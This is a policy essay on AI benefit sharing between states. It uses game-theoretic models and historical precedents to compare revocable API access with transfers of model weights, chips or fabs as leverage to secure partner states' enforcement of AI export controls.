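# Revocable API access versus transfer of model weights as leverage over partner states' enforcement of AI restraint

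## What is offered, what is asked in return, and the case for revocable access

AI benefit sharing means giving other states the use of advanced AI systems, hardware to run them, or some of the money they generate. A state that leads in AI may do this out of generosity or for its own purposes, such as getting help in restraining dangerous AI development. The leading state and the companies under its jurisdiction (together, the provider) supply the benefit, and a partner state takes on burdensome duties in return, such as stopping the smuggling of AI chips. On one view, the provider should offer metered access to its AI models, which it can withdraw if the partner neglects its duties, rather than copies of the models or chip factories, which it cannot take back.

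### The problem in one case

A provider might ask a partner for the kind of export enforcement that Malaysia carries out. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to move them there through third countries. Under American pressure, Malaysia has since July 2025 required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at the country's main airport intercepted 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million that the shippers had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press report *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Customs had seized another 72 servers there in June.

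This work puts Malaysia's data-centre investment at risk. Data centres drew RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of all the investment the country approved, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Industry insiders estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so strict inspections would affect many of the customers behind the boom. In November 2026, after a scandal over suspected chip diversion and with new American controls expected, bankers told the newspaper that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled.

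The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, then introduced a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Licensing officials will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how it coordinates enforcement with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, as The Vanguard USA reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Washington therefore already ties something Malaysia wants to how well Malaysia enforces export controls, though mostly through threats.

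Suppose a state wanted Malaysia to enforce AI restraint steadily for ten years and was willing to provide AI in return. It would have to decide what to provide and when. If it provided everything at signature, Malaysia would face ten years of enforcement costs with nothing more to gain. If it waited until the end, Malaysia would have to bear those costs for a decade with only a promise of AI in return.

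### The forms of delivery

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. They can also remove its safety layers, retrain it or build it into military and surveillance systems, as *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion piece for the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, points out. Any government can afford the hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors. These cost about $200,000 before servers for a single running copy, and a national service would need many copies. Once a partner state has the file, nobody outside that state can stop its use. The provider keeps some influence only through its ability to withhold the next model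 and through the supply of chips.

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and get answers back, usually for a price per unit of text. The weights stay on servers the provider controls. Solaiman and colleagues note that the operator of a remote API can monitor its users, limit how much they use and block them at any time. It can also change the model without notice. The developer's own government can exercise the same power through the developer. In June 2026 a US directive led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

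Rented cloud compute gives the customer more freedom, because the customer can run its own software on processors in someone else's data centre, and can even train a new model. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists as an advantage of cloud compute that the supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. The supplier is whoever operates the data centre, which may not be the state that made the chips. Chinese companies used this gap for years by renting processors in Southeast Asia and elsewhere that they could not import, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A provider that wants to be able to withdraw access reliably would do best to keep the servers at home or in the hands of its own companies.

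Exported chips belong to the buyer, but the provider can withhold future shipments. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners in November 2026 to pause deliveries of AI servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbours. For chips already installed abroad, the new BIS rule requires an operator to get American authorisation to begin using them to provide large amounts of computing to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that fears American penalties has a reason to comply, but the chips will still work if it doesn't.

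A fab, or chip factory, is the most lasting of the five gifts because it lets the partner produce its own hardware, but it is also the hardest to use. Dennis and colleagues think chip manufacturing may be viable only in regions that already have some advanced manufacturing. A fab also leaves the partner dependent on a few foreign suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. A provider with influence over those suppliers could hamper an upgrade, but it could not take back the building or the staff's knowledge.

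| Form | Who holds the asset | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Partner state | Once |
| API access | Provider | Continuous |
| Rented cloud compute | Operator of the data centre | Continuous |
| Exported chips | Partner state, or a company on its soil | Once for each shipment |
| Fab | Partner state, or a company on its soil | Once, with later purchases of machines and parts |

US law treats these forms of benefit differently, and the rules keep changing. The AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Biden administration in January 2025 and never enforced, put an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, the form of benefit that a provider is least able to take back. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule removed that control while tightening the controls on chips and remote computing.

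### Enforcement duties and the temptation to shirk

Enforcement duties are the costly acts that the provider asks of a partner. The most familiar is policing chip diversion, which takes permits, customs searches and prosecutions. A partner might also have to inspect data centres and identify their customers, which Malaysian regulations do not currently require the centres to disclose. It might have to license large training runs, so that developers on its territory would need permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. And it might have to join sanctions against states or companies that break the rules, and so give up trade with them. All of these duties are ongoing, so a port that searches containers this year has to search them again next year.

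A partner has good reason to do less than it promised. It pays for the inspectors, loses customers who go elsewhere and angers the companies it investigates. In return, it gets a somewhat lower chance that someone builds a dangerous system, a benefit every other state shares whether or not it enforces the rules. Dennis and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all states may gain if everyone keeps to common standards, but each may gain by ignoring them. A state that hopes to build an AI industry has a further motive to enforce less, because strict rules may hold its own companies back.

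Poor enforcement is also hard to see, because the paperwork for a diverted shipment can be in order. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre had first gone to a customer in Malaysia (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). That delivery took place in late 2025, after the Malaysian permit rule took effect. Gigabyte said it had all the export permits and a signed undertaking against resale to restricted destinations.

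Even the visible evidence is ambiguous. Malaysian customs seized 102 servers in June and October, which could mean that the officers are diligent, or that so many shipments pass through that some are bound to be found. A lapse may not be the partner's fault either. Singapore's authorities complained that their American counterparts had given them little information or assistance in a 2025 probe of the cloud company Megaspeed, and Malaysia's trade minister said that no foreign authority had sent a formal request about the company's Malaysian arm. A provider will struggle to tell from such a record whether a partner is shirking or lacks the laws, staff or information to do better.

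### The argument for revocable access

Partners have to keep enforcing year after year, and the argument for revocable access is that the provider should reward enforcement one period at a time. A partner that has received a model's weights keeps their value whether or not it inspects another container. Each further inspection costs it money and earns it nothing, so it has no selfish reason to continue (a simple repeated-game model makes this exact). A partner that depends on an API has such a reason every year, because it could lose the next year's access if it stopped inspecting.

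Withdrawal is also easy for the provider. A company can close the partner's accounts without having to recover goods or send inspectors. It can also respond to a small lapse by slowing the service down or offering an older model instead of cutting off access entirely. This matters because a partner may not believe a threat so drastic that the provider would hesitate to carry it out. If models keep improving, access will be worth more each year, so the partner will have more to lose without any new concession from the provider.

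Safety is another argument for API access. The agreement exists to limit who can build or misuse dangerous systems. If a provider rewards a partner's restraint with model weights, one more state holds the capability and can remove its safeguards. Rewarding restraint with chips or a fab adds to the world's capacity for training new models. A partner that later changes sides keeps much less if it only had access through an API.

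The argument depends on the provider noticing shirking, and API records show what people ask a model, not what passes through an airport. The threat is also only as strong as the gap between the provider's model and whatever the partner could still use after a cut-off. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues judged that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. Money paid in yearly instalments is also revocable. Model access would have an advantage over cash when the partner cannot get the same thing from anyone else, which will be true of some models in some years but not others.

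### Where the argument comes from

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen's 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, brings most of these ideas together. Justen asks what the US government could get in return for sharing AI's benefits, which earlier writing had treated chiefly as a matter of global welfare and equality. In one example, the United States gives allies monitored access to its best unreleased models, and the allies act at home to prevent the spread of weaponised AI. He lists nine choices the provider must make about such access, including how recent the model is, how closely to monitor its use and how fast it should run. Another is whether access can be revoked. An American provider could cut a partner off at any time if it offered API access instead of weights. Justen presents this as an option and does not claim that every bargain should use it.

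Justen also separates benefit-sharing, which largely preserves the balance of power between the two states, from power-sharing, which shifts it towards the recipient. Power-sharing includes providing frontier model weights, offensive military technology, or vetoes over how the leading state develops AI. He admits that the line is blurry, since a large enough irrevocable gift of money also confers power. The distinction weakens the case for a blanket preference for API access, because he thinks a state may want power in exchange for a real sacrifice, such as giving up its own advanced AI programme. Revocable access may then be enough to secure customs searches but far too little to persuade a state to give up such a programme.

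The main difficulty, which the post mentions in a short footnote, is that revocable benefits require more credibility. A partner using an API must trust the provider to keep serving it next year if it does its part, whereas a partner with the weights on its own machines need not trust anybody. Justen suggests several ways to build that trust, including a record of kept promises, international oversight, small reversible steps and valuable assets in escrow, which a party forfeits if it breaks the deal. He doubts that any of them would work if one state gained so large a lead through AI that it could break its word without consequences.

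The fullest classification of benefit sharing is in a 2025 report by Dennis and colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It sorts the motives for sharing into three groups: economic growth and development, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms), and geopolitical aims. Access in return for enforcement belongs to the geopolitical group, where the report mentions help with export controls and participation in safety standards. The report also sorts what a provider can share into development resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. The first two categories each include benefits a provider can withdraw and benefits it cannot. Resources include both cloud compute, which a supplier can cut off, and exported chips, which it cannot take back. Access to AI systems covers both APIs and models that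 anyone may download.

The same report lists coercion among five challenges for benefit sharing. If a country came to rely on foreign models for its public services, the provider could threaten to revoke access unless the country adopted a policy it did not want. A sudden withdrawal could leave the country worse off than if it had never accepted the benefit. Dennis and colleagues note that this effect is bad for those who care about self-determination but may appeal to those with geopolitical aims. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that a strategy built around American interests might bring near-term results but risks concentrating power further in the United States and China and leaving other countries with little autonomy.

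The case for revocable access depends on whether the power to cut off something partner states need makes them enforce AI restraint more than they otherwise would, and on whether they will accept a benefit on those terms.

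## Why a benefit delivered once stops buying enforcement

A partner state that already has everything the provider promised may still intend to enforce, but it gains nothing more by doing so. This is time inconsistency, in which a party benefits from making a promise but no longer benefits from keeping it when the time comes. Economists know the problem best from governments' promises to their own citizens, but the same reasoning applies to a partner's promise to keep searching cargo and inspecting data centres.

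### How a sincere promise loses its force

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account of this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams or levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would put less work into inventing.

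The proof needs only two periods. People make a choice x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second, while the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂. S measures how well things turn out for society. People look ahead, so x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would take into account the term

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

which is the effect of the expected policy on people's first choices, multiplied by what a change in those choices is worth. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives leaves this term out, because x₁ is already in the past. Its choice is the best one available at that moment, but the result is worse than under the original plan unless the term happens to be zero. Kydland and Prescott point out that short-sightedness is not to blame. The government may weigh the whole future correctly and still end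 up here, because nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of its choice affected what they did earlier.

In a bargain over AI, the provider's decision to hand over model weights corresponds to x₁, and the partner's later enforcement to π₂. Before delivery, the partner wants the provider to expect strict enforcement, because otherwise it won't get the weights. After delivery, enforcement still costs money but can no longer affect whether the weights arrive. The partner's promise therefore becomes unreliable, even if the partner meant it. A provider that expects this will keep the weights, and the partner will lose a deal that both sides wanted.

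Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that the government follows even when it would rather not. A partner state could write its enforcement duties into law, but its government could usually repeal the law, or keep it and cut the customs budget.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Foreign investment offers a precedent. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between a multinational company and the country where it invests. Before a mining company commits its money, it can choose among several countries and has skills that they lack, so governments offer it favourable terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how power then shifts to the host government. Local firms learn the trade, the company's profits start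 to look excessive, and the government demands more, from higher taxes to ownership of the mine.

Such seizures were once common. Governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, according to earlier research cited in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990). These firms accounted for only 4.4% of the value of foreign-owned companies in those countries, so most investors kept their property. Rich countries also changed the terms after companies had invested. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

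A provider that hands over model weights is in the mining company's position, because it has delivered the valuable thing and now depends on the other side to keep its promise. Unlike the company, the provider still has its own copy of the weights if the partner breaks the deal, but it loses the enforcement it was due in return.

The precedent is much weaker outside mining and oil. *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) notes that governments have seized foreign investments more often in mining and oil than in other industries, relative to the industries' size. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. It found that bargaining power explained the terms they got, but that in manufacturing, power did not inherently tend to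 shift to the host country.

Eden and colleagues attribute the difference partly to technology. A manufacturer that keeps bringing new products and methods gives the host government a reason to keep treating it well. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with more advanced technology were better able to keep their original terms. Foreign carmakers in Mexico even gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local firms came to depend on them and the government wanted the further technology they had promised. These cases suggest that a provider may keep its leverage after handing over one model if it has a better one to offer next year.

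### A simple model of the partner's choice

A mining company can at least take a dispute to arbitration, although Thomas and Worrall observe that no tribunal can extract more compensation than the host country is willing to pay. A provider is even less likely to find a court that could make a foreign government inspect containers, so the agreement has to be what the economist Lester Telser called self-enforcing. In Telser (1980), *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In a later version, Telser (1987), the injured party can only end the agreement once it discovers a violation, and no outsider decides whether the violation was deliberate or accidental.

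A small repeated game shows what this means for AI access. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each period is a year, and the game uses five quantities:

- b is what the partner gains each year from access to the provider's models.
- c is what it pays each year to enforce.
- o is its outside option, the yearly value of what it could still use after a cut-off, such as open-weight models or a rival supplier.
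- p is the chance that the provider both detects shirking and answers it with a permanent cut-off.
- δ is the weight the partner gives to next year compared with this year.

A partner that enforces gets b − c every year. If it shirks this year, it saves c. With probability p it then loses its access for good, so that from next year it gets o instead of b − c. Future years count for less and less, and the weights on all of them add up to δ/(1 − δ). The partner therefore enforces if

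δp(b − c − o)/(1 − δ) ≥ c

The left side is the expected loss from shirking, and the right side is the saving. Suppose b = 10, c = 2, o = 4, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 4/0.1 = 18, which exceeds the saving of 2, so the partner enforces. It would still enforce if p were only 0.06, so a provider with something valuable to withhold can deter shirking even if it fails to detect most of it.

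If the partner's outside option improves to 7.8 and nothing else changes, the expected loss falls to 0.9 and the partner shirks. Better inspections would not help, because even at p = 1 the loss would be only 1.8. Access is still worth 2.2 more than the alternative, but enforcement uses up 2 of that, and the remaining 0.2 a year is too little to keep the partner enforcing. With these numbers, leverage ends once the outside option is worth more than about 7.6, or roughly three-quarters of the value of access.

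*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) includes a model of an employer and a worker with much the same condition. The worker can take this period's wage and shirk, but the employer always finds out, and the worker then falls back on an outside option. If detection is also certain in the AI case (p = 1), the condition for access simplifies to δ(b − o) ≥ c, which is Ray's condition with access in place of wages and enforcement in place of effort.

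A provider might prefer to suspend a partner for a year rather than cut it off permanently, since a permanent cut-off also gives up any later enforcement by that partner. In the original example, with o = 4, the partner's expected loss from a one-year suspension is 1.8, less than the 2 it saves by shirking. A two-year suspension raises the expected loss to 3.4, which is enough to deter shirking. Milder responses, such as slowing the service down, would have to last longer or follow lapses more reliably. In the game, the provider also never cuts off a partner that complies, but real partners have reason to doubt this.

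After a one-time transfer of weights with nothing to follow, the partner keeps the full value of the model whatever it does, so its outside option o equals b. The expected loss from shirking becomes −δpc/(1 − δ), which is never positive. With the numbers above, it is −9. It is negative because a partner that gets caught keeps a benefit worth 10 and no longer spends 2 a year on enforcement. Raising p to 1 makes it −18, so even perfect detection would not give the partner a reason to enforce.

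This result applies only to the reward itself. Some partners will value restraint for its own sake, so c is the cost of enforcement minus whatever the partner itself gains from it. If that gain is larger than the cost, the partner needs no reward. A partner that shirks may also put at risk its trade, defence or other ties with the provider. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. A provider that gives away weights can still use such ties as pressure, but the weights no longer add to that pressure.

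Cutting off a benefit can also use up the provider's leverage. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalised the fuel-distribution facilities of several American oil companies. The United States cut off aid in 1963 under a new law that required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property without paying for it. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then nationalised virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities because it had no more aid to lose. Similar experiences in Peru and Bolivia helped persuade the US government that such sanctions were as likely to endanger American property as to protect it. Congress gradually weakened the law and had effectively dropped it by 1973. A partner that has permanently lost its AI access would likewise have no reason to enforce AI restraint for the provider's sake.

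### Weights with updates

Few providers would hand over one model and then stop. A more realistic offer is the weights of today's model plus the weights of each new one for as long as the partner enforces. The partner keeps every model it has received, but old models lose value as better ones appear. Let λ be the share of their value that old weights keep each year. After a cut-off, the partner's latest model is worth bλ in the next year, bλ² in the year after that, and so on. Leaving other outside options aside, the partner enforces if

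δp[(b − c)/(1 − δ) − bλ/(1 − δλ)] ≥ c

The first term in the brackets is the value of staying in the agreement, and the second is the value of the ageing model. With b = 10, c = 2, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5 as before, the expected loss from shirking is as follows.

| Share of value old weights keep each year (λ) | Expected loss from shirking | Does the partner enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | Yes |
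| 0.5 | 31.9 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 14.7 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 1.6 | No |
| 1 | −9.0 | No |

The partner enforces as long as λ is below about 0.969, so the promise of updates is enough if old weights lose even 4% of their value each year. Weights do leave the provider with less leverage than API access, under which the partner's expected loss would be 36 if it had no outside option. The gap remains when the partner has an outside option. Suppose that each year it can fall back on the better of its old weights, with λ = 0.9, and an alternative worth 4. Its expected loss is then about 10.9, compared with 18 under API access, but this is still far more than the provider needs to keep the partner enforcing.

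An old model can do the same work as it did on the day it arrived. Its value may fall in competition, when other countries' companies have something better, but a hospital that uses it to read scans has lost nothing. The result hardly changes if old weights keep their full value and new ones are worth more. A partner with the same costs and chances then enforces if each year's model is worth just over 2% more than the last, because its incentive depends on how much the next model improves on the one it already has.

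The usual claim that transferred weights end a provider's leverage therefore holds only when models age slowly, as they would after a successful halt to frontier progress. If the agreement works and nobody trains a more powerful model for ten years, the provider has no significant update to withhold, and a partner that received the frontier model at the start can stop enforcing and lose almost nothing. Success would thus remove most of the incentive that weights and updates gave partners to enforce the agreement. Some ageing would continue, because a model trained years ago lacks recent facts and may not suit new hardware. In the game, ageing of a few per cent a year would be enough to keep a partner enforcing, but a partner with the weights can do much of the maintenance itself.

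The provider could avoid the problem by improving its own models while everyone else stops. Partners would then be enforcing a halt that exempted the provider, the state most able to build the dangerous systems the halt was meant to prevent.

Revocable access holds up better under a halt, because the partner loses the frontier model itself if the provider cuts off access. But if the frontier stops advancing while open-weight developers catch up, the outside option o rises towards b until the partner has little to lose. How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models lag and whether the halt also covers their developers.

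The same calculation applies to exported chips, which wear out and fall behind newer ones. A halt on training more powerful models would not necessarily stop progress in chips, so the promise of future shipments might still give partner states a reason to enforce restraint after the promise of new weights no longer did.

### Payment in instalments

The provider can also split a one-time transfer into parts and deliver each only after a period of enforcement. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, showed how this could work without an enforceable contract. In their model, a seller invests in something that a buyer can use without paying. If the seller had to make the whole investment first, it would invest nothing, because the buyer would never pay. When the seller invests a little at a time, the buyer pays for each part to get the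 next.

In their worked example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, so the ideal total investment is 1, which gives a net gain of 1. After each instalment there is a 10% chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. The seller begins with an instalment of 0.20, which yields 70% of the possible gain. After five instalments, the total investment is 0.49 and the gain is 91% of what is possible. Their formula puts the five instalments at about 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The instalments have to shrink because the buyer pays for each one in order to receive the value still to come. As less remains, the seller can safely hand over only a smaller amount.

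Companies used a similar method against Vernon's problem. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical and petrochemical firms split their investments into stages, even where this made little engineering or economic sense, to have something new to offer when the host government pressed them. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled a tar-sands project in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy policy. When the project resumed, the company proceeded in six stages.

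For an AI provider, this supports sending chips in yearly shipments, or releasing several models one after another, instead of delivering everything at signature. A large final delivery would be a mistake if no other benefits followed, since the partner would have no reason to enforce in return. Shrinking instalments also suit a halt, when the provider has less and less AI left to deliver. While models are improving, each new one adds to what is left to deliver, so the provider can be more generous.

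Other work on gradualism, the practice of building up an exchange in steps, recommends that the amounts grow. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners are each unsure whether the other intends to cooperate or betray them, so they begin with low stakes and raise them as they learn about each other. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that two partners who both want to cooperate can do so this way however pessimistic they are at first. *Starting Small*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, finds that in a game with only two rounds, the stakes should be larger in the second round, but not too much larger.

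Instalments shrink in Pitchford and Snyder's model because the two sides already understand each other's temptations and the total on offer is limited, whereas they grow in Watson's because the parties are still learning whom they are dealing with. A provider faces both difficulties. At first it may not know whether a partner is willing to prosecute smugglers, so it has reason to start with a modest benefit and see what the partner does. Once it knows, its main concern is to keep enough of the benefit in reserve.

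Thomas and Worrall's model gives another reason to put the better rewards later. In it, a company that delays its payments to the host government can invest more in later years, because the government then has more to lose by seizing the investment. Ray finds the same pattern in a much wider class of agreements. Every efficient agreement eventually settles into the best terms that the party able to shirk could get, though that party may receive very little before then. A provider could offer an older model for the first few years, then the newest one to partners with a good record. The promise of better access would encourage enforcement from the beginning.

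### Why a known last year undoes the bargain

Instalments fail if everyone knows which one is the last. In a ten-year agreement under which the provider supplies access only to obtain enforcement, the partner has no future access to lose in year ten, so it shirks. The provider expects this and does not supply access that year. Year nine is then the last year in which the partner could receive anything, so it shirks that year too. The same reasoning applies to year eight and every year before it, so the agreement is worthless from the day it is signed. Thomas and Worrall reach the same conclusion about foreign investment. If there were a known final period, the host country would certainly seize the investment then, and a company that knew this would not invest.

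The risk that an agreement could end in any year weakens the partner's incentive to enforce far less than a certain end in year ten. Suppose each year there is a chance q that the agreement collapses for reasons unrelated to the partner's conduct. The partner then gives next year a weight of δ(1 − q) instead of δ. In the example with an outside option of 4, it would keep enforcing even if q were as high as 44%. A fixed term is less dangerous if the two sides can renew it well before it expires and the partner's record counts towards renewal, because then no year is certain to be the last.

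The provider could also promise a final year of access as a reward for earlier enforcement, with no enforcement required in that year. In year nine, the partner would risk losing access worth 10 and having to use an alternative worth 4. The expected loss from shirking would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7, which exceeds the saving of 2, so the partner would enforce. It would also enforce in earlier years, when it had even more to lose. But by year ten the provider would have received all the enforcement it would get, so it would have no selfish reason to keep its promise.

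## Why a benefit that can be withdrawn is hard to trust

A provider that controls the servers can break its word as easily as a partner can stop inspecting containers. The partner pays for enforcement all year and must trust the provider not to close its accounts over an unrelated dispute. Its willingness to enforce therefore depends partly on assurance, a believable promise that it will keep its access if it complies.

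### A threat needs a matching promise

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying will prevent the harm. If a gunman orders someone to stop but means to shoot anyway, his victim has no reason to obey. Schelling thought the promise to spare those who comply was especially hard to make believable when the threat is meant to force somebody to act. If an army orders its enemy to retreat a mile, the enemy will wonder whether it will then demand a second, and perhaps only a long record of kept promises can settle the doubt. A provider that asks for inspections and prosecutions is also demanding action.

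Later research concentrated on threats, though they often fail. Estimates of how often American threats succeed range from 18% to 31%. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a lack of assurances explains some of these failures. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a strong state can easily make another demand. It therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving alone states that have complied.

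They tested this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents advised their government in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Those who read that China had kept the deal were about 13% less willing to resist, and they found its threat no less believable. Chinese military superiority lowered trust in China's promises, but it raised belief in the threat about twice as much, so overall it made people more willing to give in. Although members of the public imagining a military crisis are a poor substitute for ministers choosing an AI supplier, the result suggests that a provider can treat compliant partners well without looking weak to the others.

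*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that a coercer must convince its target that the punishment depends on what the target does. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) examines why states that give in may suffer anyway, sometimes because the coercer has tied several demands to one punishment. South Africa's leaders in the 1980s saw little to gain from yielding on their nuclear programme, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". A partner whose AI access also depends on its tariffs, its digital taxes and its votes at the United Nations may conclude that searching more cargo won't protect that access. Pauly recommends attaching a separate penalty to each demand.

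A partner may also deal with one part of a government while another part holds the power to punish. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's ability to lift certain sanctions on Russia, so the White House could no longer promise relief from them on its own. The company, the export-control agency, the legislature and the next president might each be able to end a partner's access to AI. Events elsewhere can also undo a bargain. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue, which went to accounts in Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money before Iran had used any of it.

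Admitting a violation is also risky for a state, because it may invite new demands. A customs service that uncovers a large chip-smuggling ring has done its job, but has also revealed how much was getting through. If the provider responds by cutting off access, customs officers elsewhere will have less reason to look for smuggling or report it. Pauly suggests that a coercer share what it already knows, so that the target gives away nothing new by confessing. A provider could do this by passing on its intelligence about suspect buyers, which Singapore complained it had not received in the Megaspeed case.

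Some bargains do not depend on assurances. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, finds in a formal model that threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. Similarly, a partner may put up with an unreliable provider if the access is valuable enough.

### Hold-up and the exchange of hostages

Pauly distinguishes a promise not to punish from an inducement, which is a reward for doing something. AI access begins as an inducement. After a few years, a partner's hospitals and tax offices may have built their software around one company's models, and losing access would then be a punishment. This exposes the partner to hold-up, in which one party demands new concessions from another that already depends on it.

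Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the problem with a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs, including the investment. The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to slightly above $3,500, and the owner will do better to accept than to switch customers. The owner therefore stands to lose almost $2,000 a day by having invested before the terms were secure. The partner state in an AI bargain is in the same position as the press owner.

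A long contract that protects one side can leave the other open to exploitation. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, discusses the best-known example. In 1919 the carmaker General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, which made it safe for Fisher to invest in specialised equipment. Klein argues that the contract strengthened Fisher's bargaining position when demand rose and Fisher declined to build plants near General Motors' own. Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had exploited General Motors. Guaranteeing AI access carries the same risk, because a partner state that keeps access whatever it does is free to stop enforcing restraint.

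States have used hold-up against each other. Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American importers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington demanded exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. Pauly uses the case to show how a concession or a bargain can alter the next negotiation.

Companies can escape hold-up by merging, which is how General Motors dealt with Fisher in 1926. States cannot, but they may be able to use the remedy Williamson describes in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Each side gives the other a hostage, meaning something of value that it will lose if it breaks the agreement. The hostage deters betrayal and may compensate the victim. A party that planned to cheat would be reluctant to offer one, so the offer is also some evidence of good faith. Williamson adds that a good hostage is worth more to the giver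 than to the holder, who might otherwise invent a violation to keep it.

A provider might deposit money that a compliant partner would receive if the provider cut off its access without justification. Both sides would have to trust whoever decided whether the partner had complied. The deposit would also have to be large enough to matter to a government that believed its security was at stake.

No deposit would restrain a provider whose technological lead was so large that it could break any promise without consequences. AI might have made it rich enough to replace whatever it forfeited, and perhaps immune to its rivals' weapons. Partners that foresee this may refuse an agreement that both sides would otherwise want, or demand model weights at the start because the provider cannot take them back.

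### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman studied how states create this kind of dependence on purpose. He wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) with Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe in mind. Germany bought a large share of its smaller neighbours' crops, often at good prices, while each neighbour accounted for little of Germany's own trade. Hirschman distinguished the goods a state gets through trade from the influence it gets from being able to stop trading. That influence depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be, and how strong the local interests are that rely on the trade and will urge their government to stay on good terms with the stronger state.

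Hirschman's account suggests that a generous offer may be the most effective way to gain power over a partner. Cheap AI access would encourage a country's firms to rely on it and to lobby for whatever kept it available. A provider could use that leverage to get ports inspected or, just as effectively, to get a naval base.

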